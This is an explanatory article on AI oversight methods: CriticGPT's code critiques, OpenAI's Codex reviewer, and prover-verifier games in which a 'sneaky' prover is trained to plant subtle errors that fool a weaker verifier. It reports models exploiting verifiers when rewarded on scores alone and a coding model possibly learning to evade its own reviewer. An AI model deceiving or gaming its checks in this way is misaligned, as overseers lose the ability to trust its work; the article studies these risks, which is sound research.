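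CriticGPT's review of the /safedir function shows why a person has to check its comments. The first comment correctly pointed out that folders with similar names and symbolic links could get past the function's check. The suggested fix compares whole folder names, which would keep people out of /safedir_backup but still let a symbolic link through. Other comments criticized the function for opening files as read-only, although the user had not asked to write to them, and for printing error messages. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic overstated how serious these other issues were. A reviewer would learn about the important bug but would also have to decide which of the other comments to ignore.

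McAleese and colleagues also estimated how much the special training helped by comparing CriticGPT, without the search step, to plain ChatGPT models of several sizes. They estimated that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times more pretraining compute (the computation used in a model's initial training on text) to miss as few planted bugs as CriticGPT. This is a large gain for a procedure that takes fairly few resources. But the estimate applies only to planted bugs, and it depends on extending a trend line beyond the largest model they had, which they call naive.

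### Finding flaws in "flawless" answers

In another experiment, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

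The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT had reported problems in half of the answers, for example, it would have exposed bad ratings in about 12% of all answers, which is twice the 6% rate rather than four times. The contractors could also read the critique before they decided, and a persuasive but wrong critique might have swayed some of them. Still, the experiment found hundreds of errors in data that OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT, in subjects CriticGPT had not been specially trained on.

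McAleese and colleagues ran a cleaner test of human judgment using hard problems of the kind found in programming contests, where a set of tests determines whether a solution works. For each problem, they paired a ChatGPT solution that passed with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution and could not run the code. Showing them a critique of each solution did not significantly improve their accuracy.

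The team suspects that the critic had too little computation, because it got one attempt at each critique, while ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce one correct solution. The critic was also an early version without the search step. The experiment therefore doesn't show that critics can't help with hard code. But its result was "broadly negative", and it is the only experiment in the paper that checked people's verdicts against objective tests of the code.

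### The experiment nobody ran

CriticGPT was meant to improve the ratings used to train other models. A direct test would be to train one coding model on ratings from unaided people and another on ratings from people with a critic, then compare the code the models write. McAleese and colleagues did not do this because of the cost. They instead assumed that reviewers who catch more bugs give better ratings, and that better ratings produce a better model.

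They also say the assumption might fail because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and a consistent bias is worse for RLHF than scattered mistakes. If the critic flags read-only access as a problem thousands of times and half the raters accept the criticism, the coding model will learn to request write access to files when it doesn't need it, which makes its programs less safe.

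The tested code was also short, with tampered answers averaging about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), and CriticGPT could not look at other files. McAleese and colleagues add that a single critique may be weaker than debate, where a further exchange can explain the problem. OpenAI still announced in June 2024 that it was beginning to build similar critics into its rating process.

### The Codex code reviewer

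CriticGPT's best-documented successor reviews code for working programmers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025) describes this reviewer, which OpenAI trained as part of its Codex models. Maja Trębacz had earlier devised CriticGPT's search procedure. The team credits CriticGPT with shaping their methods, but writes that CriticGPT was built for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

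Programmers usually propose a change to a shared program as a pull request, which others can review before someone merges it into the program. Most earlier AI reviewers had access to only the changed lines and perhaps a few around them. The Codex reviewer can run code and open any file in the repository, the folder that holds the whole program.

For the /safedir function, this would settle questions that CriticGPT could not check. The reviewer could check whether any other part of the program creates folders next to /safedir. It could also create /safedir_backup/keys.txt in a test environment, call the function and see whether the file opens. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 this kind of access, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Better information can thus improve precision and recall at the same time, which a length modifier can't do. Training the model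 specifically for code review improved the results further.

The developers still had to choose a balance, and they put precision first. They argue that people will stop using a slow or noisy reviewer, however good it is in principle. In their view, a comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would take an hour to repair later, a programmer needs five minutes to check a comment about it, and a false alarm wastes another ten minutes. If p is the probability that the bug is real, the comment is worth making when 60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) is greater than zero, so the reviewer should be at least 21% sure. For a security hole that would create 100 hours of work, the threshold is about 0.25%, so the reviewer should mention even a faint suspicion.

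The formula favors precision only when most bugs are easy to fix, or when false alarms do much more harm than wasting time. Trębacz and colleagues believe the second, since enough false alarms can lead a team to turn the reviewer off, and then it catches nothing. This seems right for most software, but it is less convincing for the rare disastrous flaw.

Trębacz and colleagues report these figures from actual use:

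- In October 2025, the reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, it reviewed every pull request.
- Programmers responded to its comments with a change to the code 52.7% of the time.
- More than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.
- It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself. Those comments led to a change 46% of the time, against 53% for comments on people's code.

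The team also saw fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, but they give no figure. This would be the most important result, because the other numbers only measure what happened after the reviewer commented. A reviewer that commented only on the most obvious bug in every hundred programs would do very well on reactions and on the share of comments that led to a change.

In July 2026, OpenAI let teams add their own review rules to Codex, AgentPedia (2026) reported. On the code-hosting site GitHub, Codex still flags only problems of the two highest priorities, according to OpenAI's documentation. Demand for review has also grown. OpenAI's own staff were opening more than twice as many pull requests each week as in the last quarter of 2025, according to Plushcap's *July 2026 Summaries* (2026).

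### What a convenient reviewer misses

A comparison by the competing firm Augment Code gives a rough idea of how much recall is lost by putting precision first. Of the seven reviewers it tested, Codex had the highest precision, at 68%, and the lowest recall, at 29%. These numbers require a lot of caution, partly because Augment Code's own product won the test. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* also reports that another firm, Greptile, measured its own recall at 82% on the same five repositories where Augment Code later measured it at 45%. Still, high precision and low recall are what one would expect from a reviewer whose developers put precision first.

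Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes, and 200 of them contain one serious bug each. A reviewer that matches Augment Code's recall and precision figures for Codex would flag 58 of the bad changes and about 27 good ones. Of the 915 changes it didn't flag, 142 would still have a serious bug, so a clean review would lower the chance of a bug from 20% to about 16%. A reviewer with 80% recall and 40% precision would lower it to about 7%, but the team would have to look into 240 false alarms.

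The low-recall reviewer is pleasant to work with, and each of its comments deserves attention, but a lack of comments is only weak evidence that the code is sound. People may treat it as approval, and Trębacz and colleagues call such over-reliance a serious risk. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the team was already starting to see people rely on the reviewer in this way, although problems that slipped through were not yet common.

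Other evidence from 2026 suggests that many changes have little else to protect them. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents on GitHub, found that people had reviewed only 28.6% of the merged Codex pull requests in its sample of company-owned or fairly popular repositories. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code the same agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human ones. (A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey.)

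Another problem is that the Codex reviewer and the Codex programmer are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, and the programmer may learn to write code that its own reviewer doesn't flag. This kind of self-review is common. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found that Codex had reviewed about 54% of its own pull requests that had an identifiable AI review. Saunders and colleagues also used the same model for both roles in 2022, so that both would draw on the same knowledge.

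Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing the reviewer's comments on Codex's code with its comments on people's code, and conclude that it remains similarly effective on both. Their figures leave some doubt, because comments on Codex's code led to changes a little less often. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer also found a smaller share of those in Codex's code, and its performance on that code fell faster when it had less time to reason. Codex's bugs may simply be harder to find. The test also included only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it can't reveal bugs that every version of the model misses.

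Programmers' reactions are a poor guide to such flaws. In the same talk, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code that wasn't theirs. Several times she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour of digging that Codex was right. Most people would have clicked thumbs-down and moved on. She also said that data from everyday use could provide extra training signals, but a reviewer trained on quick reactions would learn to report flaws that programmers recognize at a glance and omit the rest. RLHF has the same weakness, which such reviewers are meant to correct. Tampering partly protected CriticGPT from this problem, since the rater already knew about one real bug.

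The first of OpenAI's two partial answers is to use different checkers for different purposes. When OpenAI trains models to write code, it uses automated checks that try to catch as many mistakes as possible. Trębacz and colleagues accept that these checks will raise more false alarms. The checks can also use information about the task that a reviewer of everyday code would lack. So making the everyday reviewer convenient need not weaken training. But automated checks now do much of the work that CriticGPT was supposed to help people do, and someone still has to find out whether those checks are right.

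The second answer is to treat security separately, because a missed security bug can be very expensive. OpenAI's *Codex Security*, which Axios covered in *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026), tests suspected vulnerabilities in an isolated environment and writes a working attack to confirm them. By September 2026, every pull request at OpenAI also went through an automated security review that could block a merge without human intervention, so engineers couldn't just ignore it, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), a summary of a news report.

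A working attack is also far easier to judge than a comment. If the reviewer calls the /safedir function and retrieves the contents of /safedir_backup/keys.txt, a person needs no expertise to see that the function is broken. The reviewer can follow up many weak suspicions and report only the ones that lead to a working attack. This works for flaws that show up when the code runs, but it is much less useful when the code runs without errors and does something other than what the user wanted.

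## How does a prover-verifier game teach a model to write checkable solutions?

A prover-verifier game trains a model to write solutions that a much weaker model can check, whereas a critic reviews an answer after it is written. In OpenAI's version, a large model, the prover, writes solutions to math problems, and a small model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover is sometimes told to solve the problem correctly and sometimes to write a wrong solution that the verifier will accept. The next verifier is trained on the wrong solutions that succeed, so writing that hides mistakes should gradually stop earning high scores.

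### A prover that always argues for "yes"

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. Both therefore gain from a "yes" when it is the correct answer, but when the correct answer is "no", the prover can gain only by deceiving the verifier.

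One of their tests asked whether the single plus sign in a 10 by 10 pixel image was blue. The verifier could look at only part of the image, so it needed the prover's advice about where to look. After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. If there wasn't, it sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier looked there and answered "no".

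A verifier can reach high accuracy in training without checking anything, because it might have learned to spot an accidental giveaway in the prover's messages. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the trained verifier and kept training the prover against it. They also adjusted the messages directly to make them as convincing as possible. The verifier still rejected at least about 99% of false claims, while a verifier trained with an always-cooperative prover accepted all of them. These figures come from the best of four training runs, at the point when the verifier did best on this kind of test, so a typical run would probably do worse.

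### Why the verifier has to commit first

Whether this game produces honest proofs depends on the order in which things happen. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders, which differ in whether the prover or the verifier settles on a strategy first, and in when they see the question. Most of the orders fail:

- If the verifier sees the question before it settles on a strategy, it can adopt the strategy of always giving that question's answer. It then has no use for a prover.
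- If the prover commits first, it does best by sending useless messages. Suppose half of the correct answers are "yes". Informative messages would let the verifier answer "no" with certainty in the other half, which costs the prover a great deal under the scoring rule in the paper. Useless messages force the verifier to guess, and "yes" then gets a 50% chance every time.
- If both commit at once, they may reach a good outcome, but they may also get stuck. A verifier that ignores all messages gives the prover no reason to send good ones, and a prover that sends bad ones gives the verifier no reason to listen.

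For the game to work, the verifier must commit to a rule before anyone sees the question. If the rule accepts only genuine proofs, the prover can't do better than to supply a genuine proof whenever one exists, so the verifier has every reason to choose such a rule. Game theorists call this outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy chosen with the follower's best response in mind. Anil and colleagues proved that reaching this equilibrium is equivalent to finding a reliable way of checking proofs, provided that the verifier's available strategies include one.

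### Completeness and soundness

A reliable verifier must be complete, meaning that some prover can always convince it of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one. It needs both properties because it could be complete just by accepting every claim, or sound just by rejecting every claim.

Kirchner and colleagues adapted both properties to solutions of math problems. Let x be a problem, h(x) the solution that a helpful prover writes, and v(x, z) the verifier's score for a solution z, from 0 to 1. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if the final answer in z matches the known answer, and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

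- **Completeness:** for every problem x, correct(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem x and every prover s from the same family of models, if correct(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

The second condition covers only provers from the same family because Kirchner and colleagues wanted to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size, design and training. A much stronger prover might still fool the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues don't expect neural networks to satisfy either condition perfectly. In their experiments, they looked for a helpful prover that is usually right, and a verifier that accepts most of the prover's correct solutions and resists a limited set of attacks.

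"Correct" refers only to the final answer. OpenAI illustrates the method with a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A solution that reached 45 through two mistakes that cancel out would count as correct, and a perfectly accurate verifier would have to accept it. Kirchner and colleagues concede that their definition may not capture everything people want from a legible solution.

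Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, raise a different objection: under the 2024 definition, a prover that gets a single problem wrong is not checkable, even if the verifier can reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution when it is correct, which seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "checkable". Their definition also lets them divide the work between a solver, which finds the answer, and a translator, which keeps that answer but rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested such a translator as future work.

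### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used two models from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The problems came from a collection of grade-school math questions, to which the team added 100,000 that ChatGPT had generated. They gave half of the problems to the prover and half to the verifier, so the two never trained on the same question. Each round then had four steps:

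1. **Collect solutions.** At first, these all come from the prover as it was before the game. In later rounds, provers from earlier rounds supply some of them. Each prover contributes equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and a program decides which are which by comparing the final answer with the known one.
2. **Train the verifier.** A fresh copy of the small model learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones to the same problem.
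3. **Train the prover.** A fresh copy of the large model receives a problem and, at random, either the helpful or the sneaky role. It writes several solutions, the verifier scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the well-rewarded ones more likely.
4. **Update the mixture.** The new prover's solutions join the collection, and the next round begins.

In step 2, the verifier's score V can be any number, not just one between 0 and 1. The difference between two scores gives a probability that the first solution is the better one:

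1 / (1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂))

If a correct solution scores 1.5 and an incorrect one scores −0.5, the difference is 2 and the probability is about 88%. Training pushes this probability toward 100%. Adding ten to every score for a problem would not change the probability, so a small penalty on large scores is used to keep them centered on zero.

A single model plays both roles in step 3, and only its instructions differ. Both sets of instructions tell the model to explain every step in detail. The sneaky set presents the deception as a study aid. It tells the model to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, not to point it out, and to expect negative feedback if it is too obvious. Human contractors did roughly the same job for CriticGPT when they planted bugs in code.

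The prover and verifier both return to their original weights at the start of every round, and only the mixture of solutions changes. The round 4 verifier, for example, starts without what the round 3 verifier learned, but its training collection includes wrong solutions from all the earlier provers, so it is less likely to forget an old trick while learning to recognize a new one.

The sneaky prover has to keep changing its approach as the verifier learns to catch its errors. In OpenAI's example, the sneaky solution from round 1 correctly gives Shawna's age as 9, but then gives 5 × 9 as 36. A verifier can learn to catch that by checking the multiplication. The round 3 solution calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, but the solution uses "five times" where the problem gives "three times", so the verifier has to compare the solution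 with the question. According to OpenAI, training ends when the sneaky prover can no longer produce wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

The game needs no human ratings, so training doesn't depend on tired reviewers, but it does need an answer key. For the function meant to keep outsiders out of /safedir, the nearest equivalent would be a set of automated tests. If none of the tests covered /safedir_backup, the faulty function would count as correct, and the helpful prover would be rewarded for explaining convincingly why it is safe. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is less relevant where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They hope that models trained on problems with known answers would also write checkable solutions to problems without them, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this.

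### Rewarding the prover

The prover's reward has to combine two things: whether the solution fits its role, and how convincing the verifier finds it. A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is wrong. Kirchner and colleagues tried three ways of combining them, and got the best results with one they call signed relative convincingness. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem, and the program subtracts the batch's mean score from each score. The reward for a solution is then:

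- its adjusted score, if that is above zero and the solution fits the role
- minus its adjusted score, if that is above zero and the solution doesn't fit the role
- −1, if its adjusted score is zero or below, whatever the role.

Suppose the prover writes four solutions to the problem about Shawna's father, and the verifier scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. The mean score is 0.5.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Adjusted score | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
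|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, answer 45 (correct) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Smooth, answer 75 (wrong) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Muddled, answer 45 (correct) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Clumsy, answer 36 (wrong) | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the muddled correct solution earns less than the smooth wrong one. This doesn't always happen, since a wrong solution with an adjusted score above 1 would lose more than a muddled correct one. Kirchner and colleagues designed the reward this way on purpose, because they found that training worked better when the prover put being convincing ahead of fitting its role.

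The alternative, called correctness-gated convincingness, puts the role first. A solution that fits the role receives the verifier's original score, and any other solution receives a fixed −2, which in practice is lower than any score the verifier gives. For the same four solutions, a helpful prover would receive 2, −2, 0 and −2, and a sneaky prover would receive −2, 1, −2 and −1. A helpful prover therefore always receives more for a correct solution than for a wrong one, however badly the correct one is written. Verifiers trained in games with this rule did not become steadily harder to fool, even though the rule looks more sensible.

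Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles came to write in different styles. If helpful solutions all begin one way and sneaky solutions another, the verifier can learn to judge a solution by its opening words instead of its mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small model to predict which role had produced a solution. Under the gated reward, this model could easily tell the roles apart throughout training. Under the signed reward, it could do so by the end of the first round, but it did little better than chance in the last round.

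The flat −1 may explain the difference. It trains both roles to avoid solutions that the verifier scores as less convincing than average, which probably pushes them toward the same style. The verifier then has to look for the error itself rather than rely on style. This is a hypothesis, and Kirchner and colleagues add that they may not have found the best settings for the gated reward.

The third reward ignores the roles and is just the verifier's score, so the four solutions would get 2, 1, 0 and −1. This is close to ordinary RLHF, with the verifier in place of the reward model. The prover improves for a while, then starts to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues continued training until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct, then trained the next verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the whole run. This made verifiers somewhat more robust, but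 there was no clear sign that it made solutions easier for people to judge.

### What the equilibrium theorem covers

Kirchner and colleagues also extended the 2021 proof to a game with two roles. Let q be 1 if a solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't, and let r(v, q) be the reward for a solution with score v. The theorem needs a reward with these properties:

- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂, so a solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't.
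- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

It also assumes that the prover can be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem. Theorem 1 then states that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they belong to a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier moves first.

The main step of the proof starts from such an equilibrium, with a verifier that makes no errors on the solutions it receives. If this verifier would score some wrong solution above zero, the sneaky prover could earn more by submitting it than by submitting a wrong solution that scores zero. The prover would therefore already be submitting it, and the verifier would be making an error, which contradicts the assumption. So no wrong solution can score above zero, which is what soundness means. Completeness follows in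 a similar way, since a helpful prover that gave a wrong answer could earn more by switching to a correct one.

The order of moves also matters here, because the sneaky prover has to be free to search for weaknesses in a verifier that has already committed to its strategy. Otherwise the verifier could be accurate on the solutions it receives but still accept many wrong ones that the provers haven't submitted.

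The proof assumes that the verifier can reach zero error. Kim and Lee, who prove a similar theorem for their translator, justify this step by noting that a perfect classifier would achieve it. That is a strong assumption for a model with a thousandth of the prover's compute. The theorem describes what the game's solution looks like if the verifier can check solutions perfectly, but doesn't establish whether it can.

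Kirchner and colleagues point out that neural network training is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium, and that real language models answer with some randomness and can represent only some of the possible rules. They aim for an approximate, local equilibrium by training the prover and verifier in turn. A true leader would choose its strategy by predicting how the prover will respond, but this verifier learns only from how earlier provers responded, so it is always fixing the previous round's weaknesses.

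The signed reward worked best, but it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. As the muddled solution shows, it can be lower for a solution that fits the role than for one that doesn't. The gated reward trained worse, though it meets the conditions apart from a difference in the range of scores. The theorem is therefore a reason to think the game has the right goal, but it didn't help much in choosing how to train.

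### Letting the verifier ask questions

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) argues that the original game is also limited in theory, and that OpenAI's experiments inherited its limits. In that game, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. The 2021 theorem about it relies on a verifier that never accepts a false claim. Under those conditions, the game can handle only problems in NP, where every true claim has a proof that is quick to check. If the verifier can ask questions, choose them at random and tolerate a small chance of error, it can check claims in PSPACE, which covers every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

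Allowing for some error in the one-message game doesn't solve the problem, because an equilibrium then no longer guarantees reliable checking. Hammond and Adam-Day prove this with a small example in which one input can be far more common than the others. The verifier's loss is averaged over inputs, so the verifier minimizes it by doing well on the common input, even if that means making mistakes on the rare ones. The game can therefore settle into an equilibrium in which the verifier is easy to fool.

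For grade-school math, the restriction to NP hardly matters, since a written solution is enough to prove the answer. The problem with averages matters more, though the sneaky prover partly makes up for it by searching for the wrong solution to each question that is most likely to convince the verifier. But the sneaky prover doesn't choose the questions, so a rare type of question on which the verifier often accepts wrong solutions would have little effect on the verifier's training.

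Hammond and Adam-Day propose a game in which the prover and verifier take turns over several messages. Faced with the claim that Shawna's father is 75, the verifier could ask which sentence makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya. They also replace the average with the worst case. The verifier tries to minimize

(largest error on any true claim) + (largest error on any false claim)

and the prover tries to minimize the first term minus the second. They prove that the approximate equilibria of this game, with the verifier leading, are exactly the valid interactive proofs, meaning those in which the two error rates add up to less than 1.

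The paper acknowledges that such an equilibrium is hard to reach, because nobody can measure the largest possible error from a limited set of examples and the verifier has to anticipate the prover's response. In the main experiment, GPT-4o tried to convince the smaller GPT-4o-mini that Python programs met their specifications, and half of the programs contained a small planted bug. After eight rounds of training, the verifier in the multi-message game was around 11% more accurate than one trained alone, the largest gain of any method apart from a variant with two provers.

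The comparison is less impressive than it sounds because the lone verifier had learned to reject too often. When Hammond and Adam-Day changed the training to correct this, its accuracy rose considerably. They also didn't use their more advanced methods for worst-case training in these experiments, so the results provide little evidence about whether the equilibrium in their theorem is attainable.

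More recent theory deals with tasks in which the verifier must rely on human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single prover can be enough when, for example, the result would not change if a small share of those judgments were wrong.

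## Did prover-verifier training make solutions easier for people to check?

People judged solutions from OpenAI's game-trained prover more reliably than solutions from a prover trained only to get right answers, but only about as reliably as solutions the model wrote before the game began. The game therefore made the model more accurate without making its solutions harder to check, though the model solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness. The tests with people covered only grade-school math.

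### Training for right answers alone

Kirchner and colleagues trained the same model without a verifier, rewarding it only for correct final answers, which a program checked. The model became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it started solving each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was correct. After about 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

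This reward did not favor solutions that were easy to follow. A solution that tried three methods before reaching 45 received the same reward as a clear one.

The team then tested how well people could judge such solutions. They recruited 75 contractors, gave them 45 seconds per solution, and collected 15,983 judgments. Contractors judged whether the whole solution was valid, not just the final answer, and could not use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. One example solution added the weights of five animals and a container to get 260 pounds. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the model, so guessing would have been right half the time. The analysis left out four contractors who did no better than guessing.

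Contractors could reliably tell whether the starting model's solutions were correct. They took longer to check solutions from the model trained only to get right answers, and made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

Some of the extra errors may have come from harder problems rather than worse writing. The team needed both a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, so it couldn't use the roughly one-third of problems where the model's 128 attempts were all correct or all incorrect. A more accurate model fails mainly on harder problems, so its remaining problems were probably harder to judge too. Still, the unintelligible samples leave little doubt that the writing got worse.

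West, Anderson and colleagues (2026) expect this problem to spread well beyond math. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, they argue that as models improve, their reasoning may become difficult or impossible for weaker models and people to follow.

### A verifier that takes longer to fool

During the first few rounds of the game, the sneaky prover learned to write wrong solutions that scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. It needed more training to do this in each later round, which suggests that the verifier was improving.

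Another possible explanation is that training for one role interferes with the other, because the helpful and sneaky provers are one model with different instructions. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this interference is why the helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round. To rule out interference, they trained separate models that played only the sneaky role, using each of the three rewards they had tried for the prover. These models also took longer to fool the verifiers from later rounds.

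Larger verifiers were harder to fool. After at least one round of the game, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack for 8,000 training steps. The main verifier, a tenth of that size, remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

In another test, the verifier had to pick the best solution from a large set written by the helpful prover, half of them correct. A larger set makes this harder because it is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier badly overrates. Verifiers from later training rounds picked a correct solution more often.

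Neither test establishes soundness, which requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution that any similar prover could write. The team describes its attacks as "far from complete" and did not try many of the standard methods for fooling language models. The results show that an attacker needs more computation to fool the later verifiers.

### Sneaky solutions with smaller flaws

As the verifier improved, the sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to see. In an early problem, John spends three hours on three exams. The first takes 45 minutes and the second twice as long, which leaves 45 minutes for the third. The sneaky solution adds 45 and 90 to get 110, multiplies 3 by 60 to get 150, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33.

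In a problem from round 3, Tom and Jerry have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The sneaky solution adds up the rooms correctly but divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. That means four gallons rather than three, so each friend pays $100 instead of $75. The rest of the argument is fine. (Not every late solution was this subtle. Another from round 3, which the verifier also scored highly, gives November 11 days.)

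To measure the trend, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of each solution. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low. The flaws had therefore become concentrated in fewer portions, but GPT-4 could still find them.

These solutions may also have become harder for people to judge, but that is less certain. In a pilot study, ten contractors had one minute to judge each sneaky solution. Their accuracy was fairly good at first but fell from round to round. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results, and the team labels the study "potentially flawed". Fatigue could have caused the decline by itself, although practice would have made a real decline look smaller. The team still reports the decline as a finding in the paper's abstract, without this warning.

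The same pilot produced the only human results for provers trained just to maximize the verifier's score. Contractors' accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. Because the pilot had only ten people and a questionable design, this result is weak evidence that the sneaky role is necessary for legibility.

### Helpful solutions that people could judge

The results for the helpful prover are more reliable because they come from the study that randomly assigned solutions to 75 contractors. Over the training rounds, the prover solved more problems, and contractors judged its solutions more accurately and quickly. The choice of problems should have worked against this result, since later provers were more accurate and their remaining problems were probably harder.

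By the end of the game, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the starting model's. Their accuracy had improved during training, so the early rounds must have made solutions harder to check, and the later rounds reversed that.

Kim and Lee put the final accuracy of the model trained with the game at about 60%, against 80% for the model trained only for right answers. OpenAI says the game improved accuracy half as much as training only for right answers, which implies that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

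| Model | Problems solved | Contractors' judgments of its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | About 40% (implied) | Reliable |
| Trained only for right answers | About 80% | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Helpful prover after the game | About 60% | About as reliable as before the game |

The starting model was a high baseline for legibility because it had already been trained on math derivations written by people. "As legible as the starting model" therefore means roughly as legible as a model that imitates human solutions.

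The study does not compare the two training methods at equal accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues concede that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to read. If a model stopped at 60% accuracy had been as legible as the game-trained one, the game would not have made solutions any easier to read. The researchers point out that there is no principled way to know when to stop, and the game at least removes the need to guess.

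The team was surprised to find that solutions a small language model could check were also easier for people to check. The small model was the verifier in the game, and nobody in the training loop rated solutions for clarity, so it was not obvious that the game would help people.

### How weak the verifier can be

The game worked only when the verifier was much weaker than the prover, but not too weak.

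| Verifier's compute as a share of the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, a weak prover and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Much the same pattern of training as in the main experiment |
| Equal | A strong prover with poor legibility, and a verifier that did not become harder to fool |

With the smallest verifier, the prover's writing became incoherent. One problem asked for the age of Shawna's father, which is 45. The prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "useful concepts", changed the ages into dollars, multiplied 3 by 5 to get 190 and answered 385. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier this limited may be unable to check the solutions at all. If so, training would not reward the prover for making solutions checkable, but for any text that happened to score highly.

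The paper explains the failure differently when the prover and verifier are the same size. A sneaky prover that closely resembles its verifier can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes, so the verifier has trouble learning to catch its wrong solutions. The paper adds that poorly chosen training settings could have caused both failures. The human judgments for the equal-sized verifier also come from the flawed pilot.

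The large human study used only the main verifier, which had a thousandth of the prover's compute, so it is unclear whether training with a verifier closer to 1/60 of the prover's compute would make solutions easier or harder for people to judge. This could matter for much stronger provers. If the size ratio is what counts, developers would have to enlarge the verifier along with the prover, and a larger verifier might accept arguments that people can't follow.

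### The legibility tax

The gap between 60% and 80% is an example of a legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write checkable solutions. Whether easier checking justifies that loss depends partly on how many mistakes readers still miss.

Suppose a user accepts every solution that a reviewer approves. In an invented example, the reviewer misjudges 20% of the game-trained prover's solutions and 40% of the correctness-only prover's, which is close to the difference OpenAI reports. On 100 problems, the results would be:

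| Method | Correct solutions written | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only for right answers | 80 | 48 | 8 |
| Prover-verifier game | 60 | 48 | 8 |
| High accuracy with no loss of legibility | 80 | 64 | 4 |

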